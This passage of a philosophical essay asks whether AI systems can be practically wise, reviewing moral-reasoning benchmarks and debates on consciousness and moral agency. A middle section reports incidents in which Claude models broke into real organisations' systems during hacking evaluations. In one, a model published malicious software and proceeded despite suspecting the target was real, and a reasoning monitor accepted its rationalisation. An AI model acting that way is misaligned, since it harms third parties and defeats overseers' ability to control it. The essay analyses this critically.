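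Models that did well in mathematics, coding or general knowledge did no better on this test, and correlations with four well-known benchmarks were all close to zero. This fits Aristotle's remark that young people can be good at mathematics but lack practical wisdom. The scoring method may also help explain the result. In most model families, the largest model did not score highest, possibly because smaller models write out more of their steps and so have more chances to meet a criterion. If so, the test underrates models that work through steps without writing them down.

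These scores do not necessarily show poor judgement, because human experts did not get full marks either. Experts who wrote what they considered high-quality analyses of about 500 words averaged 0.53 or 0.55 out of 1, depending on which side they argued for. No short answer can mention everything that bears on a moral problem, and a wise answer may deliberately leave out a lot.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the models and the philosophers had different tasks. The models wrote an answer, while the philosophers listed everything an answer should cover. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task, using 100 of the same scenarios. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered in each task, with items weighted by importance, for five of the seven models compared.

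| Model | Covered when writing a list | Covered when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' lists also contained points that the philosophers had left out. In a separate comparison of 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted more than twice as many considerations listed only by the model as listed only by the philosopher. They also argue that 44% of the original criteria were too narrow to meet the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

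This is a good defence of the models' knowledge but a weaker one of their judgement. The last two rows of the table are for Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, small, old models whose lists were nearly as complete as those of the best models. Listing what might matter in a dilemma is therefore apparently not very hard for a language model. The larger models do better when they have to write an answer, which requires selecting and organising. Zhu and Lazar also treat list-writing as evidence of knowledge, and say that organising a reasonable answer is a different ability, which developers still need to train better.

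A more direct test of wisdom would give models the tasks psychologists use with people, such as the one about the 15-year-old girl who wants to get married, and score models and people by the same standard. Nobody seems to have published such a study in 2026. The results would be hard to interpret, because psychologists have been publishing these tasks and descriptions of high-scoring answers for decades, and models may have trained on them.

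### Why a good answer may not show a good capacity

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service in Alabama, that performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam can perform perfectly without competence, but will fail when the questions change.

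Language models' training data include nearly all the standard dilemmas of moral philosophy and psychology, along with what people have written about them. The paper therefore recommends new cases, written so that a model can't guess what the questioner wants to hear. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships.

The paper also recommends asking the same question in different ways. Researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they picked from a list or replied briefly in their own words. Someone who understood the question would not change their answer because of its format.

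A third recommendation is to vary the details of a case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie is about a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The hospice example from earlier could become such a test. The AI system advised the daughter to mention her brother's name and see how her father responded. That advice should stay the same if the brother's name or the colour of the curtains changes, but it should change if the father said last week that he never wanted to hear of his son again, or if he is too confused to follow a conversation. A system that passed hundreds of such variations would be hard to dismiss as a good mimic, because it would be tracking the features that make the advice good.

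The evidence is mixed. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that adding irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that some human cognitive biases were stronger in models' moral decisions than in people's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on ready-made moral scenarios, because in real life nobody marks out the morally important facts, and much of good judgement consists in picking them out. In their own experiments, models did as well as people or better under favourable conditions, but irrelevant factors could also sway the models.

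In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on testing moral competence, published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that most of this work checks whether a model's verdict matches a human one on carefully selected cases. They would prefer researchers to assess the quality and consistency of a model's reasoning on unfiltered material. But the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. In *MoReBench*, a model's score for its thinking trace only loosely predicted the score for its final answer, and the relationship was unclear without a correction for length.

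May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The argument supports only the weaker claim that, if the right tests don't exist yet, nobody has shown whether current systems have it. A failure on a variation would count against a particular model, but models change quickly, and developers have since replaced some of the models that failed above.

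Competence in this sense also has no direct connection with consciousness. It requires that the right considerations produce the output, which researchers can investigate by changing the considerations and seeing how the output changes. So a functionalist about wisdom would also recognise the gap between performance and competence. Someone who thinks wisdom needs felt experience has to argue for a further gap, which none of these tests would detect.

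### Right once and right every time

Practical wisdom is a settled ability, so occasional good judgement is not enough. People consider a friend wise because of how the friend has behaved over years, and one disastrous lapse can outweigh a lot of sensible advice. An AI system can have such lapses and still get a high average score on a test.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect with questions unrelated to morality. The 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a group only if a model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.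 The best of them scored 92.4%, and one of the weaker models tested scored 18.6%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right and its errors fall at random, it will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The same would be true of a person, and people also slip on easy questions, so a fair comparison would need human scores under the same rule. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception, which matters less to someone asking for advice in writing. In *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, which announced the exam, Kelly (2026) reported that models had made significant progress over the previous six months.

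The method is still worth copying. Nobody knows how the best current models would do if they had to give sound moral advice on every try and every variant. Their reliability matters more for a widely used system than for a nurse, who advises perhaps a few hundred families in a career. If a million people consulted a system and 2% of its answers were badly wrong, 20,000 people would get bad advice, and most would have no way of knowing it.

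### A failure of judgement in action

Advisers can recommend prudence without having to act prudently themselves. Several incidents in 2026 provided rare evidence of how AI models behave when good judgement would mean giving up on a task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case and published a much longer analysis. In each test, the model had to break into a made-up target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

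The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Soon after reaching the internet, it settled on a plan that required publishing harmful software in a public collection from which programmers install code. It spent most of the session trying to do this and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems, all probably belonging to security companies that routinely examine new code, installed the software. The model used access details leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.

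The model's written reasoning contains what looks like a sound moral judgement. Early on, it wrote that one site's defences seemed like "the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that carrying out the plan on the real internet would be an attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet it had found was probably simulated, and carried on. In Aristotle's terms, it had the general premise but got the particular one wrong, like someone who knows that light meat is healthy but does not recognise that the meat in front of him is light.

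Anthropic took roughly this view in July, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that description, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of the total. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly did not while pursuing the task.

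The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not seen the instruction saying that there was no internet access. That instruction was false, but it gave the model a reason to expect a simulation. Models also do much of their training in simulated settings, so the guess was not absurd. The model's behaviour in other experiments is harder to excuse. The researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It gave up this route only when a message stated outright that the system was real, and even then,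 in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence of real effects had grown stronger. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually lowered its estimate of that chance. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of these cases. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

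Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name resembled that of the made-up target. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when the researchers reran that moment many times, it stopped in only 5.5% of the runs. When they told it that it could abandon the task without penalty if the test environment had broken down, it gave up every time, within a few steps of discovering that its original target was gone.

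### How people lose their judgement

Some of this also happens when people continue with a bad project. Pilots sometimes continue towards their destination through weather that would have kept them on the ground if they had seen it before take-off. Aviation researchers call this plan continuation bias. Each sign of trouble is small enough to explain away, and turning back becomes harder as the destination gets closer.

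Mythos 5 showed something similar over a much shorter span. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed, the model stopped 90% of the time if it saw the reminder immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three steps in between. The reminder was still in the text the model was working from, but the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed it.

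The better judgement of the fresh copies also has a human parallel. The psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) found that people reason more wisely about a friend's troubles with a partner than about their own. They call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was wise about everyone's affairs but his own. The difference disappears when people think about their own situation as an outsider would. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 were outsiders in this sense because they had no half-finished plan to protect.

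Aristotle treated lapses of this kind as weakness of will. He thought that people overcome by passion have knowledge but don't use it, and compared them to drunks who can recite verses of philosophy. This describes a model that can identify real systems and knows that attacking them is wrong, yet attacks one anyway. But Aristotle blamed appetite and anger, and most people assume that Claude has neither. If they are right, the incidents undermine the earlier reassurance that a system without appetites would at least not have its view of a situation distorted by them. Training that rewards finishing tasks can apparently produce a similar distortion, whether or not anything inside the model resembles an emotion.

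The comparison with people has limits. Nobody has put human security experts through the same exercise, so it is unclear how many would have stopped. Most would know, without having to work it out, that they were in an office connected to the real world. A person's lapse would also be limited to that person, whereas a model's fault recurs in every copy. Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact figure, because the testing system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the model was right, this time, that its surroundings were simulated.

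A model's faults may be easier to correct than a person's, though. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of the runs. Anthropic never found a single cause of the problem, but it thinks that removing some exercises from Mythos 5's training contributed. These exercises set the model impossible tasks and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Staff preferred using the version trained without them, but Anthropic now believes that removing them was a mistake. A version trained on a wider range of such exercises showed less biased reasoning. This resembles Aristotle's idea that people acquire good character by practising it, except that a developer can add the practice to a model's training within months.

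The company's usual checks before release had not revealed how serious the fault was. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because the monitor also accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions, up from about 1%. This is a reason not to judge a system's wisdom mainly by how well it explains itself.

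### What the results support

Suppose the daughter in the hospice describes her situation fully and asks one of the best current models what to do. The evidence suggests that most people would find its advice at least as good as a professional columnist's, and that it would mention most of what a moral philosopher would want included. She has less reason to be confident that the model has weighed these things well, because the tests are weakest on weighing and experts disagree most about those scores. She has less reason still if an important fact is buried in a long, emotional story or left out. None of this evidence would justify letting a system act for her over many hours, without someone checking what it did, on a task it could not finish properly.

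The evidence is too uneven to say whether AI models have functional wisdom. They clearly have some of the abilities it requires, such as recognising what can matter in a dilemma. But the incidents show that a model with an ability in one setting may not use it in another, and a settled disposition is supposed to ensure that it does. Newer models have come closer to this, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still failed in about a third of the runs in Anthropic's reconstruction, which is too often for their judgement under pressure to be called settled.

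The results don't resolve the questions about consciousness, feeling and personal stake. A philosophical zombie would get the same marks as its conscious twin on every test described here, so high marks cannot show that a model feels anything. Low marks cannot show that a lack of feeling caused them, since people who feel a great deal make mistakes like those of Mythos 5. A lack of feeling would also make it hard to explain why other models, presumably no more conscious than Mythos 5, made the same mistakes less than half as often.

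## Whether acting for good reasons requires consciousness

Some philosophers think a being that feels nothing cannot act for reasons, so a philosophical zombie would lack something essential even if it passed every test of judgement. If they are right, a system without consciousness could do what a wise person would do, but could not do it for the same reasons.

An action can have a cause without being done for a reason. Sandis illustrates this in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* with the example of oversleeping. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, the oversleeping explains their absence, but it is not a consideration they acted on. If they keep oversleeping and go to a doctor about it, they do act for a reason, because they take the problem to count in favour of going. In the hospice example, one of the nurse's reasons for her advice was that a father who still hoped to make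 peace had very little time. Training explains how the AI system came to give the same advice. The dispute is about whether the father's lack of time could also be the system's reason for giving it.

People disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) admits that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but points out that nobody can prove it of rocks either, and sees too little evidence to suppose that algorithms feel. The arguments on both sides therefore concern what a system could do if it felt nothing. If a system turned out to have feelings, the objection would not apply to it, though it might still judge badly.

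The answer also depends on which kind of consciousness is meant. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse distinguishes experiential awareness from reflective self-consciousness, a standpoint from which someone can take a view, evaluate it and revise it in light of reasons. A wise judge needs something like reflective self-consciousness, since someone who cannot reconsider a view is not wise. The controversy is about whether a wise judge also needs experiential awareness.

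### Building a moral agent without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Semler argues that the team could succeed because four capacities are central to moral agency and none of them requires felt experience.

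The first capacity is action. Semler uses the standard theory of action to answer the objection that a thing that feels nothing wants nothing, and so has nothing to act on. On this theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. People have many such states without feeling them. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. An intention is mostly a plan, which need not be felt either.

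These examples show that a conscious person can have a belief or desire without feeling it. A critic could answer that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because the person is conscious in other ways. Semler points out that the leading theories of belief contain no such condition. They define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role. The critic therefore needs a different theory of belief, because the intuition that robots have no beliefs is not enough.

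Semler's second capacity is the possession of moral concepts. Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents, because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. Experience seems to matter more here, since someone who had never been hurt might not fully know what "pain" means. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno similarly thinks nobody can master the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling judge to a blind woman with a device that detects the frequency of light. She could sort objects by colour and draw most of the conclusions sighted people draw, but she would not grasp why some colours calm people or cheer them up.

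Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even how it does so, so it would be odd to say she has no concept of blue. Having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For moral concepts, this probably includes being able to tell a moral rule from a convention. A robot could know that people try to avoid pain, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. Semler accepts that this is a real gap, but says that nobody fully grasps any concept, and that the robot would know enough to have obligations and meet them.

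The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, requires an agent to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision when the reasons change. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower one on which he would hurt no one. If he is responsive to moral reasons, he notices the danger to the bystander, counts it against the quick route and takes the slower one. He would also choose differently if the bystander moved.

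People usually respond to moral reasons partly by feeling. They wince when they see someone in pain, or feel uneasy at the thought of hurting someone. Véliz holds that an agent has to "feel the pull" of a reason in order to respond to it. Semler grants that feeling helps people notice moral problems quickly. But people also make moral decisions coolly, and sometimes they rightly go against their strongest feeling. If we learned that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons.

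The last capacity is moral understanding. An agent could follow a moral rulebook, and so respond to reasons in a limited way, without understanding why they are reasons. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and infer the verdict from the explanation and the explanation from the verdict, including in similar new cases. These are all reasoning abilities, and none of them seems to require feeling.

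Even so, it seems strange that anything could understand why torture is wrong without knowing what suffering is like. Semler answers that people constantly understand wrongs they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is a refugee. Someone who has only been sad does not know what depression is like, and a depressed friend may resent the comparison. Nobody can imagine what an octopus feels when it suffers, yet people understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

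The octopus example supports the argument less than it seems to. People may be unable to imagine an octopus's pain, but they know from their own experience what pain is, and this may be why they care whether an octopus feels any. Véliz says that a person can sympathise with a woman in labour without having given birth, but needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. Semler recognises that the examples cannot rule out this requirement, because everyone in them is conscious, and that the claim about wholly unfeeling agents is partly speculative. But Semler asks defenders of the requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad would not be enough, and how feeling a little pain could help someone understand the rest of morality.

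### Why Véliz thinks a zombie has no values

Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity and breaks promises as people do, but feels no pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies, because they make decisions that people used to make.

1. A moral agent must be able to govern itself and respond to moral reasons.
2. Responding to a moral reason means caring about something and understanding its moral significance.
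3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything, or understand what it is to harm someone.
4. Algorithms feel neither pleasure nor pain.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents, and a perfect moral zombie would not be one either.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the woman's struggle is not a reason for the robot, because it has an instruction to help in such cases but no wish to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. The robot may have a list of "values" with numerical weights, but Véliz argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

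Part of the case depends on what machines could do in 2021. Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that the only way to change what it does is to reprogram it. This no longer describes language models well. If a user points out a fact that counts against a model's advice, the model will often withdraw the advice without being reprogrammed. Véliz could reply that the model is still not responding to the fact *as a reason*, because it doesn't care. The argument would then depend entirely on the third premise, which is the one Semler rejects.

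Véliz defends it with David Hume's principle that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that sentiments or passions must do so. Semler answers that many modern followers of Hume define a desire by its function, which is to combine with beliefs to produce action. A robot could have a state with that function, directed at other people's welfare. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the theory that people do everything for their own pleasure. If people sometimes do the right thing without expecting to feel good about it, moral motivation does not depend on a pleasant feeling.

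The second reply only partly answers the objection. Véliz can agree that people don't help others in order to feel good and still think nothing would matter to someone who had never felt anything. The functional account of desire is a better answer because it narrows the disagreement to whether an unfelt state counts as caring about others if it reliably makes an agent protect them, even when this sets back its other goals.

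Semler also suggests that an unfeeling agent might have fewer selfish desires, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. This seems too hopeful. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems to finish a task, so an AI system can apparently have goals that compete with people's interests whether or not it enjoys reaching them.

Véliz's evidence from human beings concerns psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and report what others consider right but show no real remorse. Research has also connected callousness with a high tolerance for pain. This suggests that feeling helps people to become moral, but psychopaths are conscious, so they do not show what happens without sentience. Their deficit also shows in how they treat people, whereas a zombie's would not. Semler notes that psychopaths' other problems governing themselves might explain their behaviour, or that they might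 simply be bad moral agents.

### The soldier who does not care

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments in 2015 against weapons that choose their own targets. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first argument, which is that machines could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles, and nobody can. This is close to the argument that wisdom follows no rule, and it has the same weakness, since a system can learn from examples. The three philosophers also don't commit to a view of what judgement needs instead of a list. They think it might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom or something else, and that a computer could have none of the candidates they consider. Semler replies that if the problem is with lists of principles, it concerns how engineers program machines,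 not consciousness.

Their second argument grants that a machine's decisions might be as good as a soldier's.

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot do so, because it does not act for reasons at all.
3. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting machines make these decisions, however good the decisions are.

To support this, they describe a sociopathic soldier (quoted at length in Dombrovszki 2021, *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The soldier's country is fighting a just war of defence. He spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules allow. But he doesn't count harm to others as a reason against an act, and he may have joined up because he loves following orders. They argue that if it seems wrong to send this man to war, it is wrong to send a machine.

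Much of the criticism concerns the first premise. *Should we stop killer robots* compares a conscientious soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time, and doubts that anyone should prefer the soldier. In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) imagines two countries that agree to fight only with machines, in a zone without people. The argument from reasons would also count against this war, even though it would be far better than one in which people died. Dombrovszki adds that self-driving cars may also have to make life-and-death decisions, and most people welcome them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that a large enough gain could outweigh their objection, so these cases do not refute it, but they suggest that it has little weight when many lives are at risk.

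Whether armies should use such weapons is a separate question from whether a machine could be wise. For wisdom, the first premise is hardly controversial. Aristotle already says that a just person chooses just acts for their own sake. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which the sociopath does not support. He is conscious and can presumably feel pain. He is alarming because other people's suffering has no influence on what he decides. If his orders and the rules permitted something cruel, he would do it. An unfeeling machine could differ from him in this respect. If it treated the suffering an order would cause as a reason against obeying, and would refuse a cruel order for that reason, it would be more like the soldier we want than like the sociopath.

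### The argument from pride and shame

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), approaches the question through responsibility. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires some understanding of moral concepts and basic principles, as well as the ability to see which facts make a principle relevant and to apply it in clear cases. For example, a person must see that the rule against killing applies to pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. Himma also assumes that this deliberation and understanding presuppose consciousness, so an artificial moral agent would have to be conscious.

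Himma acknowledges that the conditions don't mention consciousness, so the premise that they require it needs support. One reason Himma gives is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. This may be a good reason not to punish a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't recognize that a loaded gun is relevant to the rule against killing. The argument would apply to wisdom only if being wise required being a fit target for praise and blame, which is a separate issue.

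One objection is that Semler has lowered the standard and described something that is not truly a moral agent. Semler replies that the robot can act for moral reasons and has the capacities on which many theories base responsibility. Anyone who thinks that only conscious actions count has to explain what is special about them, and may have to exclude much of what people do without awareness, as when a driver brakes without noticing. A critic could answer that the driver is still a conscious being. Semler concedes that people who base responsibility on emotions, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson did, will not be convinced.

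According to Behdadi and Munthe, the debate over whether machines can be moral agents is stuck between a standard conception of moral agency and a functionalist one, and has few practical consequences. Véliz thinks it does have practical consequences, because if machines are not moral agents, a human has to take responsibility for what they do. For wisdom, we can at least ask a more definite question, whether a system's lack of conscious experience would make any difference to its judgement.

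### Would knowing what pain is like change the verdict?

In 2016, Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who also builds robots, asked whether engineers like him could create a robot with phronesis, which he took to be practical reasoning that is holistic, affective, balanced and creative. To build such a robot, they would have to express these qualities mathematically, and he offered a first attempt that drew on Aristotle, Kant and Leibniz. He concluded that no robot could have phronesis, but that engineers could build a "zombie" phronetic robot. He said his laboratory could already do so and offered videos as proof.

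If "affective" means felt, the first half of this answer is almost true by definition. The second half is a stronger claim, because it implies that engineers can formalise whatever practical wisdom contributes to behaviour. Groff and Symons deny this, and a few demonstrations from 2016 could not establish it. The demonstrations might show that a robot behaved well in situations its builders had prepared, but practical wisdom matters most in situations that nobody prepared for.

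Suppose, though, that someone did build a perfect zombie and it took the nurse's place in the hospice. It would advise families as well as she does, change its advice when the facts changed, learn from conversations that went badly and notice when a daughter was holding something back. By definition, its lack of feeling would never alter its judgements or actions. So anyone who denies that it has practical wisdom must say that practical wisdom includes something that makes no difference to either.

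One might say that a person who truly sees a father's hope for what it is has to feel something, and that seeing it this way is valuable even if it changes nothing. But this view needs a further argument to show that the value belongs to wisdom rather than to compassion or companionship, which a foolish person can offer too.

Unlike perfect zombies, real machines differ from people in much more than feeling, so it is a practical question whether a lack of experience would lead them to worse verdicts. Experience does influence human verdicts. A doctor who has had kidney stones may take a patient's pain more seriously than a colleague who has only read about them. Véliz describes sentience as the foundation of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine what an action would do to someone and flinch, or look forward to the result.

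Véliz also predicts that a machine without this laboratory would rely on proxies. Programmers who want to keep it from causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. It would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmers could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would fail again in the next case they had not foreseen.

The example shows that crying is a bad proxy for harm, but not that unfeeling machines are limited to bad proxies. Human parents can't feel their child's pain either. They judge it from her face and voice, and they hold her still for the needle because they know the pain will be brief and the disease could be much worse. A machine could know both things. For most decisions, what matters is how badly someone will suffer, for how long, and whether they would think it worthwhile. People have described and compared their pains in great detail, and they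 show how bad a pain is by what they will give up to avoid it.

Human experience has not been a reliable guide to what babies and animals feel, although it should be most useful there because there are no reports to learn from. Until the 1980s, doctors who knew what pain was like often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many of them thought that babies did not feel pain as adults do. Measurements of stress hormones in the babies' blood helped to change the practice, and a judge without feelings could have understood those measurements.

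Véliz's argument is stronger when it concerns why pain is bad at all. People who have been in pain don't need anyone to tell them that it is bad. A system that had never felt anything would have to rely on what others said or how they behaved. Its verdicts could be as good as theirs as long as the testimony was reliable. But suppose it learned from a society whose members believed that their slaves hardly felt pain. Unlike a slave owner, the system could not use its own experience of pain to imagine how a whipping would feel. It might still notice that the slaves screamed and struggled just as their owners would have done, and reject the belief as inconsistent, but it would have one fewer way of finding the mistake. Most slave owners did not use their own experience in this way, so its value in practice is hard to judge.

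### From moral agency to wisdom

Semler and Véliz disagree about moral agency, and their conclusions do not automatically apply to practical wisdom. Moral agency is a threshold that an ordinary selfish adult with poor judgement passes without being wise. At each step of the argument, Semler asks only whether an unfeeling robot would have enough of the relevant capacity to pass that threshold.

The argument about action applies unchanged to practical wisdom, because a wise person doesn't need a different kind of belief or intention from anyone else. The arguments about concepts, responsiveness to reasons and understanding need a further premise, that whatever experience adds above the threshold either makes no difference to the quality of judgement or is available in some other way. Semler concedes that an unfeeling agent might have a less rich conception of what makes acts wrong, and that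 a man betrayed by a friend may come to understand disloyalty more deeply. These concessions don't affect whether the agent has obligations, but they matter more to whether anyone should go to it for advice about a disloyal friend.

Researchers could test part of this premise by looking for dilemmas in which people who have been through something, such as a betrayal or a serious illness, give better advice than well-informed people who have not. They could then see whether a system that had learned from thousands of first-hand accounts did as well as the first group. If it did, a system could gain the richer understanding without the experience, at least as far as that understanding affects advice. If it consistently did no better than the second group, experience would look harder to replace.

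A moral agent only has to be able to act for moral reasons, but Aristotle's wise person does so reliably and for the sake of acting well. Semler's robot could meet this higher standard only if an unfelt desire for other people's good can be as firm as a good person's, and if having that desire counts as caring about them. Whether the desire can be that firm is an engineering question. A functionalist can accept that it counts as caring, but Véliz cannot.

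Semler's moral agents can be morally responsible, but practical wisdom may not require this, since it is not obvious that someone must be open to blame to judge well. A reader who thinks only conscious beings can be blamed could therefore reject Semler's conclusion about moral agency but accept most of the argument as it applies to judgement.

Véliz's conclusion also needs an extra premise, that only moral agents can be practically wise. Aristotle would agree, since he thought a wise person had to be good and to act as wisdom requires. But the Berlin Wisdom Model does not require its expert to be a moral agent. If Véliz is right, unfeeling systems cannot have practical wisdom in Aristotle's full sense, but they might still have functional wisdom. Véliz doubts that they will ever match human moral judgement, but this is a prediction about their abilities that tests could prove wrong.

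Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that people might recognise that a system had gone beyond copying human verdicts if it worked out moral principles, intended to act on them and revised them when it found inconsistencies. Lu defines all three by their function and leaves open whether full moral agency also requires consciousness. Lu draws a comparison with the game-playing machines Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Observers explained Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov by the rules that people had given it and its enormous calculating power. AlphaGo later found moves in Go that professionals began to study and copy, so it became natural to say that it had some insight into the game.

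The comparison with AlphaGo is helpful, but Go has a final score. People could tell that AlphaGo's strangest moves were good because they won games. If an AI system reached a moral judgement that no human had reached before, no score would show whether it was an insight or a mistake. People would have to decide whether the system's reasons were good, as they would with a person who disagreed with everyone else.

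## Whether good judgement requires felt emotion

When the daughter in the hospice asks the nurse for advice, the nurse's emotions can matter in several ways. Unease may alert the nurse that the daughter is leaving something out. Pity for the father may keep her on the ward after her shift to find out what he wants. She may feel sad when he dies. Her sadness changes nothing for him, but most people would think less of a nurse who never felt it.

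So emotion might contribute to practical wisdom by drawing attention to what matters, supplying motivation, and being part of the right response. A system that felt nothing might have another way of noticing that the daughter was holding back, or another source of persistence. It is harder to see what could replace sadness if sadness is part of the right response to the death.

### Aristotle on feeling the right things

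The idea that some feelings are right in themselves comes mainly from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes emotions as states that come with pleasure or pain, and holds that virtue concerns them as much as it concerns actions. A good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, for the right reasons and for the right length of time. Aristotle remarks that people take a man for a fool if he doesn't get angry when he should, because he seems not to feel what is happening to him and unlikely to defend himself. Aristotle combines the three jobs in this example, since the man fails to register an insult, won't do anything about it, and is at fault simply for not being angry.

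Aristotle also distinguishes the virtuous person from the self-controlled one. Suppose two people each find a wallet and return it. One badly wanted to keep the money and had to resist the desire, while the other was glad to give it back. For Aristotle, only the second is fully virtuous. Since he thinks full practical wisdom requires full virtue, the first person is not fully wise either.

A system without feelings resembles neither the person who returns money while longing to keep it nor the person who is glad to return it. The closest case Aristotle discusses is a god. He thinks it would be absurd to praise the gods for temperance, since they have no bad appetites to moderate, and he credits them with contemplation instead of the moral virtues. The same reasoning would deny temperance to a machine, but it applies less well to justice. Aristotle denies the gods justice because he thinks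 it ridiculous to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, but AI systems already do work of that kind.

### Patients who know better and choose badly

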